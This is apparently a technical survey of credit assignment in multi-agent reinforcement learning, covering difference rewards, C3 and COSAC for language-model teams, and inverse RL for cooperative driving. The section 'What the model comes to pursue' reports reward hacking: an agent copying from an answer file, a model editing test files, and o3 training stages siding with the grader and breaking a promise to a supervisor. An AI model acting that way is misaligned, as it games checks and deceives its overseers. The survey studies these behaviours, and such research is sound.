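Castellini and colleagues also tried to prove that their credit leaves the average policy update unchanged, but their proof treats the sum of baselines over the rest of the episode as independent of the agent's current action, even though that action affects later states. Suppose an agent's opening move decides whether the team receives 10 or 0 on the next step, whatever anyone does then. Both opening moves earn the same immediate reward, so the credit on the first step is 0. On the next step, the baseline equals the reward, so the credit is 0 again. The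 agent therefore can't learn from the credit that one opening move is worth 10 more than the other. COMA can capture such a delayed effect if its critic is accurate, because the critic estimates the whole future return.

### Estimates from local information

A simpler substitute predates both methods. As Castellini and colleagues describe it, Mitchell Colby and colleagues had each agent learn to predict the team's reward from the state and its own action, then subtract the prediction for a default action. The agent doesn't need to know what its teammates did.

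The local estimate makes the reward less learnable. Suppose an agent in the two-site example is at B and its teammate chooses each site half the time. The agent estimates the team's score without it as the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, wherever the teammate actually is. Its reward is 16 − 8 = 8 when the teammate is at A and 6 − 8 = −2 when the teammate is at B. The exact difference rewards are 6 and 0. The local estimate is still aligned, because the subtracted number does not depend on the agent's own choice, but the reward changes by 10 with the teammate's choice, just as the team's score does. Dr.ReinforceR did better than a version of this method in both grid tasks.

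### Checking a critic by replay

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return, but Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator made it possible to check the credit the critic gives each agent. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps, choosing from 20 actions at each step. Moghaddasi trained teams eight times with each of four kinds of feedback and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long.

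| Feedback to each agent | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Team's reward | 26.6% |
| Number of cells treated in or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from one-step replay | 20.9% |

The reward for treating cells near the fire is easy to learn from but not aligned, because it rewards two agents for treating the same cell. It helped, but the difference reward did better in all eight pairs of runs. To save computation, Moghaddasi replayed only the current step, so the difference reward left out any spread that a firebreak stopped later. In this task, reducing noise evidently mattered more than including long-term effects.

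The four COMA-style critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's return well, each explaining more than 90% of its variation. To check the credit they assigned, Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode. The critics' credits were 9 to 42 times too large, depending on the number of replays. The size error alone might not matter, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. Each critic also ranked the 20 actions in almost the same order for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics. Even with 256 replays per action, the results were too noisy to establish the correct ranking.

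Random events and the other seven agents affect the return far more than one agent's choice does, so a critic can predict the return accurately while learning little about individual actions. It is also trained on the outcome of only one action at a time. Half of the policies trained with this critic had stopped learning by the end of training, but a change that kept most of them learning did not bring the burn score below the score achieved with the team's reward.

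### What alignment leaves out

Alignment concerns changes by one agent at a time, so a team can get stuck even when the difference reward is aligned. Suppose each site adds to the score only if two agents cover it, and both agents are at B. The score is 6, and each agent has a difference reward of 6. If one agent moves to A alone, the score and its difference reward both fall to 0. Each agent therefore has good reason to stay, although the score would be 10 if they moved together.

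Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues, in *Learning in Complex Domains*, studied a harder version, in which three rovers had to observe a point of interest at the same time. Until two others are in place, a rover that approaches the point does not change the team's score, so it earns no difference reward. They instead trained rovers on simple rewards, such as one for approaching points of interest and one for forming groups, and had each rover follow whichever was better aligned with the team's score in its current situation. Moghaddasi describes another remedy, D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent when calculating its reward. An agent alone at A would then get credit for what it could achieve with a partner.

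A broader objection is that alignment does not account for the agent's limits. An aligned reward guarantees that any improvement the agent finds will help the team, but not that the agent can find one. Wolpert and Tumer assumed learners good enough to do well on a learnable reward, and acknowledged that learnability leaves out other things that make learning hard. If an agent plans three steps ahead and the nearest uncovered site is five moves away, every plan it considers has the same difference reward, even with the noise from its teammates removed.

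Some rewards fitted to agents' limits also fail the alignment test. In Food-Shelter, for example, the forager's bonus rewarded visits that did nothing for the team, yet it raised the team's return. An aligned reward may therefore not be enough for a bounded agent, and a misaligned one may work better.

The difference reward can still be used to evaluate an agent's behaviour while another reward guides it. Each Food-Shelter agent could keep its bonus for unvisited squares but adjust the bonus's weight according to its own difference reward instead of the team's reward. Replays in the grid's exact simulator could provide that difference reward.

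## Credit for each language model in a team

Replaying an episode is the most direct way to find out what an agent contributed, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Language models in a team usually cooperate by adding messages to a shared text. For example, one might write a plan for solving a maths problem, another might follow the plan, and a third might check the answer. If the text contains everything that the later models read, a researcher can replay the episode without a separate simulator by cutting the text off at any point, inserting a different message and letting the team continue from there.

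Some of these teams are large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites the company Moonshot's report that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps. Yet a team often receives a single score at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

When a team shares one score, a weak member can get credit for a strong member's work. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which a Thinker reasons about a problem and a Solver reads that reasoning and gives the answer. In some pairs, the Solver did better alone. Suppose a Solver answers 80% of questions correctly whatever the Thinker writes. The Thinker then receives a score of 1 for 80% of its messages, regardless of their quality. Training methods usually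 compare each score with the average for the same question, so over many runs the Thinker's updates roughly cancel out. The Thinker drifts instead of improving, and this isn't visible in the team's high score.

### C3: trying a different message

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed C3, which measures the credit of each message by running the alternatives to it. C3 was the only one of the 84 papers and systems Zhang had collected by May 2026 that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

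C3 first runs the team and saves the text as it stood before each message. At one of these points, the agent whose turn it is writes several alternative messages. C3 adds each alternative to its own copy of the saved text, and the remaining agents finish the task from there, once or several times. The credit for a message a is

credit(a) = average score after a − average score after the other alternatives

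Suppose a model writes four plans for a maths problem and the team continues from each plan four times. The plans lead to three, one, two and two correct answers, for averages of 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Each plan's credit is its average minus the mean of the other three averages, so the first plan gets about 0.33, the second about −0.33, and the last two get 0.

COMA's critic also compares an action with its alternatives, but it predicts their values and holds the teammates' actions fixed. C3 uses real scores and lets the later agents react to the new message. It samples only a few alternatives because a language model might write too many different messages to list.

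### When the credit is exact

C3's main condition is that the saved text must be the complete state of the team. After any message, restoring the saved text must give the same probabilities for all later messages and the final score as restoring the true state of everything involved. Chen and colleagues met this condition by building each agent's input only from the question, earlier messages and fixed templates.

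The proof also assumes that the agent writes its alternatives independently, that the continuations are independent, and that the researcher fixes the number of continuations before seeing any scores. The correct credit for message a is Q(a) − V, where Q(a) is the team's expected score after the message and V is the team's expected score before the agent writes anything.

The average score after a has the expected value Q(a), because restoring the text gives the same chances of each outcome as restoring the true state. The other alternatives are independent draws from the same model, so the average score after them has the expected value V, the expected score averaged over everything the model might have written. The difference between the two averages therefore has the expected value Q(a) − V. C3 excludes a from its own comparison group because a good message would otherwise raise the average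 it is compared with.

Exact here means correct on average, and a single estimate can be far off. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance of a credit is

σ²/c × n/(n − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the score after a given message. If the team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. Four alternatives with four continuations each then give a standard deviation of about 0.29, nearly as large as the credits in the example above. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

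### Comparison with a learned critic

To compare C3 with a critic, Chen and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. One copy, the Reasoner, wrote a plan for a maths problem, and the other, the Actor, wrote the solution. The researchers collected four plans for each of 500 problems and four continuations of each plan. They trained a critic on 400 of the problems to predict a plan's average score. They kept the other 100 for testing and ran 16 new continuations of each test plan as a reference.

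They then measured how well each method's ranking of the four plans matched the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. C3 scored 0.69 with its four continuations, and the critic scored 0.29. A second set of 16 continuations agreed with the reference at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score this test could show. Training the critic on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. However, the critic was a small network trained on few examples. It also needed no new runs to judge a test plan, while C3 needed 16 new runs for each problem.

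In longer chains, four continuations were often too few. The researchers split each message's continuations in half and checked whether the two halves gave the same ranking of the team's opening messages.

| Team | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.16 |
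| Chain of five agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages differ little in value. Their true values had a variance of 0.003, compared with 0.077 for the plans in the two-agent chain, and the noise was about twice as large as in that chain. The researchers' reliability formula implies that the chain of ten would need roughly 200 continuations per message to match the two-agent chain. C3 is still correct on average for the chain of ten, but any single ranking is almost entirely due to chance.

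The two-agent team solved more competition problems when trained with C3 than with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, or MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. Each method had eight scored runs per problem. With messages limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. On two easier sets of problems, all three methods scored between 92% and 97%.

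The advantage was much smaller when messages could be longer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team solved 88.5% of MATH500 before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Some of the gain under the tighter limit may therefore have come from learning to finish messages within that limit.

Running the alternatives did not increase the computation needed for training. C3 arranged its eight runs per problem as a tree, with two plans and four solutions to each, so the models wrote ten messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. In the setting with longer messages, C3 used 120 million tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO. This reduction depends on reusing earlier messages, which is only possible if their text is enough to restart the team.

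### When the text is not enough

Besides writing to each other, many language-model agents search websites, change databases and send emails. Chen and colleagues say that re-running can still be exact if the system logs every tool's inputs, outputs, version and side effects, the contents of any memory, and every decision about which agent acts next. A restart must restore all of this. The system can redraw random elements, such as a simulated customer's mood, from the correct distribution, which adds noise but no bias. C3 has no guarantee if anything that is neither restored nor redrawn in this way affects what happens next.

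Suppose a two-agent team handles a complaint about a faulty kettle. The first agent decides what to do, such as "refund the order now" or "ask for a photo first", and the second carries out the decision with tools. A refund sends the money and deletes the order from the shop's database. If, with the order still in place, an immediate refund earns an average score of 0.6 and asking for a photo earns 0.9, C3 should give them credits of −0.3 and 0.3 respectively.

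C3 tries the refund first, then restores the text and tries the photo request. The text still shows the order as open, but the order is no longer in the database, so the second agent can't find it and the team scores 0. The refund gets a credit of 0.6 and the photo request gets −0.6, so training would teach the first agent to refund without checking. Repeating the experiment with thousands of complaints would produce the same error and pay out real money each time.

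The shop could avoid this by giving each run its own copy of the database and a test version of the payment tool. The database would then be part of the saved state. The customer is harder to restore, because they will remember any refund email they have received. A simulated customer could replace the real one, but the credits would then be exact only for the simulated customer.

A recording of a live website is also incomplete because it contains only the pages that the original run visited. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly runs depart from their recordings when a different model takes over partway. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time. Judging the new model against the old recording would have meant scoring 92–97% of its later decisions in situations that never arose.

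Another option is to have a language model simulate the environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven models, giving each one the current state, the action and the program code behind the action. When an action changed the state, the models predicted the new state correctly only 10–23% of the time. Some were much better at imitating the tool's reply. GLM-5, for example, got 82% of the replies right but only 21% of the new states. A database simulated this way could confirm a refund without correctly recording which order was refunded. The researchers ran the models without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

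Even a team that only exchanges text may not restart in exactly the same state. A language model keeps the results of earlier calculations in memory as it writes. Restarting it from the saved text recalculates them, and small rounding differences can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects the credit for single tokens at such close choices. Two restarts from the saved memory gave different credit in 9–23% of cases because the continuations were random. Restarting from the text changed the credit in a further 14–28% of cases. Chen and colleagues describe this disturbance as nearly zero on average, so it may add noise to C3 without much bias.

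### COSAC: credit from a fitted formula

C3's continuations may be impractical when each score is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge the result. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates credit without additional scores. It runs the team on a batch of examples and fits a formula that predicts the team's score as a sum, with one term for each agent's action. The agents then write imagined continuations, and COSAC scores these with the formula.

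An agent gets credit for its own term and for its influence on later agents. Suppose the first of two agents chooses answer A or B with equal probability, and the formula gives its A a value of 0.1 and its B a value of 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the agent gets a credit of 0.1 from its own term when it chooses B. Suppose also that the second agent answers B 80% of the time after a B and 20% after an A, and that its B adds 0.4 more than its A. The first agent's B raises the second agent's chance of answering B from an average of 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total credit of 0.22.

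COSAC needs 12 scores for 12 runs with four agents and four continuations for each agent in each run. C3 would need 192 more, by Deshmukh and colleagues' count. COSAC still has to generate text for the continuations. The accuracy of its credit also depends on the formula, and a sum cannot describe every task. In one test, two agents earned a reward if they both chose even numbers or both chose odd ones, so neither choice had any value by itself. Adding a term for each pair of choices raised the share of variation that the formula explained from 18% to 64%, without requiring more scores. But the number of such terms grows quickly as more agents interact.

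The researchers tested COSAC on ten multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, answered in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' reasoning and choices. When the agents were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward over all of training was 0.72 with COSAC, 0.66 with a shared score and 0.56 with C3. When they were rewarded for individual correct answers, COSAC's average was still the highest, but the shared score was slightly ahead at the end of training, 0.92 to 0.90. The researchers had chosen questions on which the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve. They also measured rewards on the training questions, so the test shows how fast the agents learned but not whether they could answer new questions.

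C3 did better than a shared score in Chen and colleagues' experiments but worse in Deshmukh and colleagues' tests with artificial teams. How the researchers used their scores may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues used the same eight scores to assign credit to both the plans and the solutions in their two-agent tree. Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of scores, and C3 used many of them on continuations, so it could make fewer updates.

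COSAC's results on programming were less clear. A planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in turn on ten tasks, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. COSAC averaged 0.95 during training, compared with 0.87 for a shared score, but one task accounted for 81% of this improvement. COSAC did better on four tasks, the same on two and worse on four. In 22 of 30 paired runs, the two methods ended with the same reward.

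### CCPO and SEPO: removing an agent or asking for ratings

Li and colleagues proposed two simpler methods for their Thinker and Solver. CCPO runs the Solver again without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone, which is a difference reward with sending no message as the default action. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the two scores. The team's score gets more weight if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

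Each question takes four team runs and four runs of the Solver alone, so the models write 12 messages instead of eight, and the number of answers to score doubles. A single comparison is also noisy. If the Solver is right half the time with or without help, the Thinker gets a credit of 1 or −1 by chance in half of the comparisons.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of its particular message. This shifts the credit for all the alternative messages at a given point by the same amount, and more runs do not remove the shift. However, the shift does not change how those messages rank. Li and colleagues also proved that subtracting the Solver's separate score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged. The shift matters more for comparing credit between agents.

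SEPO needs no additional runs. A checker gives the team 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two agents rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale, and these ratings determine each agent's share of the responsibility. If the Thinker's share is 0.6 and its average share for that question is 0.5, its reward is 1.02 after a correct answer and −1.02 after a wrong one. The adjustment is small so that flattering ratings cannot outweigh a wrong answer, but SEPO does not guarantee that the ratings are accurate.

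With one training method, CCPO beat the shared score on MATH500 by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 42.5% to 52.5% but lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a second training method, the results were also mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for pairs of Olmo3-7B models.

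| Problems | Shared score | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| AMC23 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Gaokao2023 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| MinervaMath | 27.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain many of the differences. The methods also used different amounts of computation.

### What the model comes to pursue

Exact credit measures how much a message changed the score, not whether the score reflects what the designer wants. For example, a Reasoner might find a file of answers and tell the Actor to copy from it. If the grader checks only the final answer, C3's definition gives that message high credit, and training will reinforce it.

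A good score also doesn't show what a model has learned to pursue. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about their graders. They studied single models, not teams.

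The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

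A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Setting the grader against the users matters because a model told only about the grader might assume users want the same thing.

The test covered four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader.

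In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents now set completing the task against honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the full paper on these experiments, reports the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
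|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing only under the first belief would have made the later model look safer.

The researchers also tested a model that another group had trained on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. It had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one set of tasks, its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This fits the explanation that rewarding outcomes can teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. However, the evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

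## Inferring drivers' rewards with tree search

A designer who can count worms, wins or correct answers can test whether a guidance reward works. Nobody has such a score for considerate driving. Engineers can list things that matter, such as keeping to a chosen speed and accelerating gently, but they can't say how much weight each should get. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates these weights from examples of good driving. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) combines IRL with tree search to learn rewards for cars that have to make room for one another.

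### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal treatment of the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and described every reward function that would make the observed behavior optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator's action in each state must lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those that follow any other action. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it gives every state a value of zero. In a task that never ends, any other constant reward also meets it.

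Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 3 and always goes right, to the desk in cell 6. It may earn a reward for reaching the desk or for every step to the right. If someone moves the desk to cell 1, the robot will go left under the first reward but still go right under the second. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, studied how to choose a policy for a new environment when the rewards that fit the old behaviour favour different policies there.

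The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator and a known transition rule P, it consists of all the rewards of the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. V can be any function of the state, and it equals the state's value under R. The penalty ζ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or positive for all others. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this formula from one agent to a team that shares a single reward.

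For example, suppose the robot is in cell 5, where V is 1, and that V is 0.9 in cell 4 and 0 once the task ends. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives a reward of 1 for stepping right to the desk and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 − ζ, or 0.19 − ζ, for stepping left. The robot's behaviour is therefore consistent with any reward up to 0.19 for stepping left. V is unknown as well, and setting both V and ζ to zero everywhere produces the all-zero reward.

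Watching the robot for longer does not help, because the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Watching the same demonstrator in a different environment can help, as it would if the desk moved. Ng and Russell instead proposed choosing a feasible reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero reward, but the chosen reward need not be the demonstrator's.

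### Several drivers at once

When agents interact, the best action for one depends on what the others do. Many methods for inferring the rewards of several agents therefore assume that the demonstrators are at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that observing a single equilibrium can reveal little about the agents' rewards.

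Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. If both hunt the stag, an observer learns that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to the hare. The observer learns nothing about what they would earn if both hunted hares, because neither could bring that about alone. Hunting hares together is also an equilibrium in the original game, but a reward of −10 each for doing so fits the observation equally well and can remove that equilibrium.

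How often agents take each action reveals more about their rewards if they choose with some randomness, favouring better actions. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that even then, an observer can generally recover only each action's reward averaged over what the other agents do. Suppose two drivers act at the same moment and the second gives way half the time. Merging might be worth 10 to the first driver if the second gives way and −6 if not, or it might be worth 2 in both cases. The average is 2 either way, so the first driver's choices don't reveal which reward is correct. A car with the second reward would keep merging even if nobody gave way.

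More agents also require more data. The number of samples in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 6,561 in each state for four drivers with nine manoeuvres each. The guarantee also assumes a simulator that accepts any state and any combination of actions. Some newer methods need no simulator and leave the ambiguity unresolved. For instance, *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward for each agent from fixed recordings, and its stated aim is to find a representative set of rewards, not the true one.

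### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real drivers are inconsistent. If a driver sometimes takes the motorway and sometimes a slower road for the same trip, there may be no informative reward that makes both choices optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) drops the assumption that every choice is optimal and instead assigns a probability to every trajectory.

They describe each trajectory τ by a list of features f(τ), such as miles on each type of road, and define its reward as the weighted sum θ·f(τ). The learner then looks for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. When actions have certain results, it has the form

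P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If f̄ stands for the expert's average features, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

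L(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z

The gradient of the first term is f̄. For the second, the chain rule gives

∇log Z = (1/Z) × Σ f(τ) × exp(θ·f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) × f(τ)

which is the average of the features under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̄ − Σ P(τ) × f(τ)

or the expert's average features minus the features the model expects. If the expert has more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

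Suppose there are three possible trajectories, whose single feature has values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the expert always takes the third. At a weight of 0, the trajectories are equally likely, so the expected feature value is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30. At a weight of 1, their probabilities are about 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44. The expected value rises to about 0.56, so the gradient falls to about 0.24.

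Because this expert never takes a worse trajectory, the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. The weight would grow forever unless the learner stopped or penalised large weights. An expert who averaged 0.56 would get a weight of about 1. The formula assumes that demonstrators are near optimal and that mistakes become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a careless expert who values the feature highly from a careful one who values it only a little.

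Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. A map of over 300,000 road segments provided the transition rule, since a given turn always leads to the same road. The researchers learned one set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The map contained no other traffic, so the model did not have to predict how anyone would react.

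### Estimating Z from samples

Summing over every trajectory is practical only in small environments with discrete states, but cars have continuous positions and speeds. Many early IRL algorithms also had to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward, using exact knowledge of the environment.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from sampled trajectories instead. Their algorithm alternates between improving a policy for the current reward and using trajectories from that policy to improve the reward. A policy does not produce trajectories with exactly the probabilities in the formula, so each sample gets an importance weight

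w(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / ρ(τ)

where G(τ) is the trajectory's return under the current reward and ρ(τ) is the probability that the policy produced it. The features the model expects are then approximately Σ w(τ)f(τ) / Σ w(τ), summed over the samples.

In the three-trajectory example, suppose the reward weight is 1 and ten samples include the 0.2 trajectory once, the 0.5 trajectory twice and the 0.8 trajectory seven times, matching the policy's probabilities. Their plain average is 0.68, which would give a gradient of 0.12. The importance weights are about 12.2, 8.2 and 3.2, and the weighted average is 0.56, which gives the correct gradient of 0.24. Finn and colleagues found that they could not recover good rewards without these weights, which some earlier methods had left out.

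The researchers used the method on a real robot that learned to place a dish gently in a rack. The robot produced the samples itself, so they did not need a simulator. A robot arm can try the task many times, including with bad movements, but cars on a public road cannot practise collisions.

### Tree search as the sampler

Kurzer and colleagues got their samples from a tree-search planner for simulated traffic, which Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018) had introduced in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Each action combines a change of speed with a sideways movement. The search uses a version of UCT in which all the cars choose at the same time, and it keeps separate statistics for each car's actions. It starts with a few actions in each state and adds more as simulations revisit that state.

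The 2018 planner makes cars cooperate by multiplying the other cars' rewards by a factor between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully cooperative) and adding the result to each car's own reward. The researchers set the reward weights by hand, whereas the 2022 study learned them with IRL.

The learner starts with random reward weights. For each gradient step, it draws starting positions for the cars and runs a tree search at every decision, using the current reward. The search returns an estimated return Q for each action it tried. Each car then chooses an action with the softmax rule, because always taking the best one, as an ordinary planner does, would produce too little variety to estimate Z. The researchers found the softmax temperature by trial. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions along a car's trajectory gives ρ(τ). The learner then computes the gradient, updates the reward weights,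 and discards the samples before the next step.

The importance weights also correct a bias that comes from choosing one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver with three equally good routes. One splits off at the first fork, and the other two share a road until a second fork. Choosing evenly at each fork gives the routes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while the maximum-entropy formula gives each a third. Dividing by ρ makes each sample of the second and third routes count twice as much as a sample of the first, so the three routes have equal total weight on average.

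The correction is only approximate for the cars, whose actions are continuous. ρ(τ) includes the chance of choosing an action from those the search tried, but not the chance that the search tried it. If the search concentrates on one kind of manoeuvre, the importance weights do not fully compensate for this.

### What the drivers' reward contains

The reward has seven features. Four measure how closely the car keeps to its desired lane, its desired speed and the centre of the lane, and how gently it accelerates. For example, the speed feature is 1 at the desired speed, 0 when the car is 10% too fast or too slow, and −1 at 20% or more. The other three features record collisions, leaving the road and physically impossible actions. The reward is either linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features, or a small neural network that also receives the lane, speed and lane-centre features from the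 previous step.

All the drivers share the same weights. They can behave differently because each has its own desired lane and speed, which the planner receives as inputs rather than infers. The method therefore cannot discover that one driver is patient and another aggressive. Apart from collisions, the features describe only the driver's own trip, so the weights also do not measure how willing a driver is to give way.

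When computing the gradient, the learner treats each trajectory as if one driver had produced it alone, with the other cars as part of the environment. This lets the same reward work for any number of cars. But as with the Food-Shelter agents, every driver's environment keeps changing during training. Kurzer and colleagues acknowledged that this could make learning unstable, but reported that it did not in their experiments.

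### Comparison with hand tuning

The study used six traffic scenarios, each with a fixed number of cars and obstacles but varying starting positions. For each scenario, the researchers produced 50 expert trajectories, each 10.4 seconds long. These came from the same planning program that the learner used for its samples, not from human drivers.

The researchers trained both versions of the reward for 2,000 gradient steps and compared the results with a reward they had tuned by hand over many days. The table shows how the learned rewards changed the average distance to the three nearest expert trajectories, where a negative number is an improvement. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, in the share of trajectories that reached the desired speed and lane with the neural reward.

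| Scenario | Distance, linear (m) | Distance, neural (m) | Desired speed, neural | Desired lane, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a merge for an approaching car | −0.02 | −0.04 | +1 | +7 |
| React to an approaching car | −1.56 | −3.58 | +79 | +9 |
| Merge into moving traffic | −1.14 | −1.22 | +60 | +3 |
| Adjust position, then merge | −0.49 | −0.40 | +48 | −11 |
| Change lane so another car can merge | +1.54 | −0.38 | +41 | −17 |
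| Let another car merge before changing lane | −0.67 | −0.76 | +41 | −15 |
| Average | −0.39 | −1.06 | +45 | −4 |

The neural reward brought the cars' driving closer to the experts' in all six scenarios, although one scenario accounts for more than half of the total improvement. It never caused more collisions than the hand-tuned reward. When a car had to change lane to make room for another, the linear reward did worse than the hand-tuned one and raised the collision rate by five percentage points. Both learned rewards helped cars reach their desired speed much more often, but in the last three scenarios the cars reached their desired lane less often.

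Neither version matched the experts completely. The average distance stopped falling at 1.98 metres for the linear reward and 1.30 metres for the neural one. Kurzer and colleagues suggested that a larger network might do better.

IRL replaced days of hand tuning with an automatic procedure that worked about as well or better. But the experts and the learner used the same planner and the same simulated traffic, so the test left out most of what makes human driving hard to explain. The researchers hoped that recordings of expert human drivers could replace the planner's trajectories, but they did not test this. They also reported no results outside the six scenarios.

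### Errors in the search and the traffic model

Each gradient step requires an estimate of how cars would drive under the new reward. If each step used ten simulated runs, 2,000 steps would need 20,000 runs, with a tree search at every decision. Finn and colleagues avoided some of this work by reusing old samples with adjusted importance weights. Old samples become less useful as the reward changes, because they contain few of the trajectories that score highly under the new reward.

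A poor search can distort the reward without any visible failure. In the three-trajectory example, suppose the expert averages 0.56, so the correct weight is about 1, but the search never finds the 0.8 trajectory. Importance weights cannot restore a trajectory missing from the samples, so the model's average is at most 0.5 whatever the reward. The gradient therefore stays positive and the weight keeps rising. Finn and colleagues had a similar problem with small batches of samples, and solved it by adding the demonstrations to the samples. Kurzer and colleagues' published algorithm uses only trajectories from the search.

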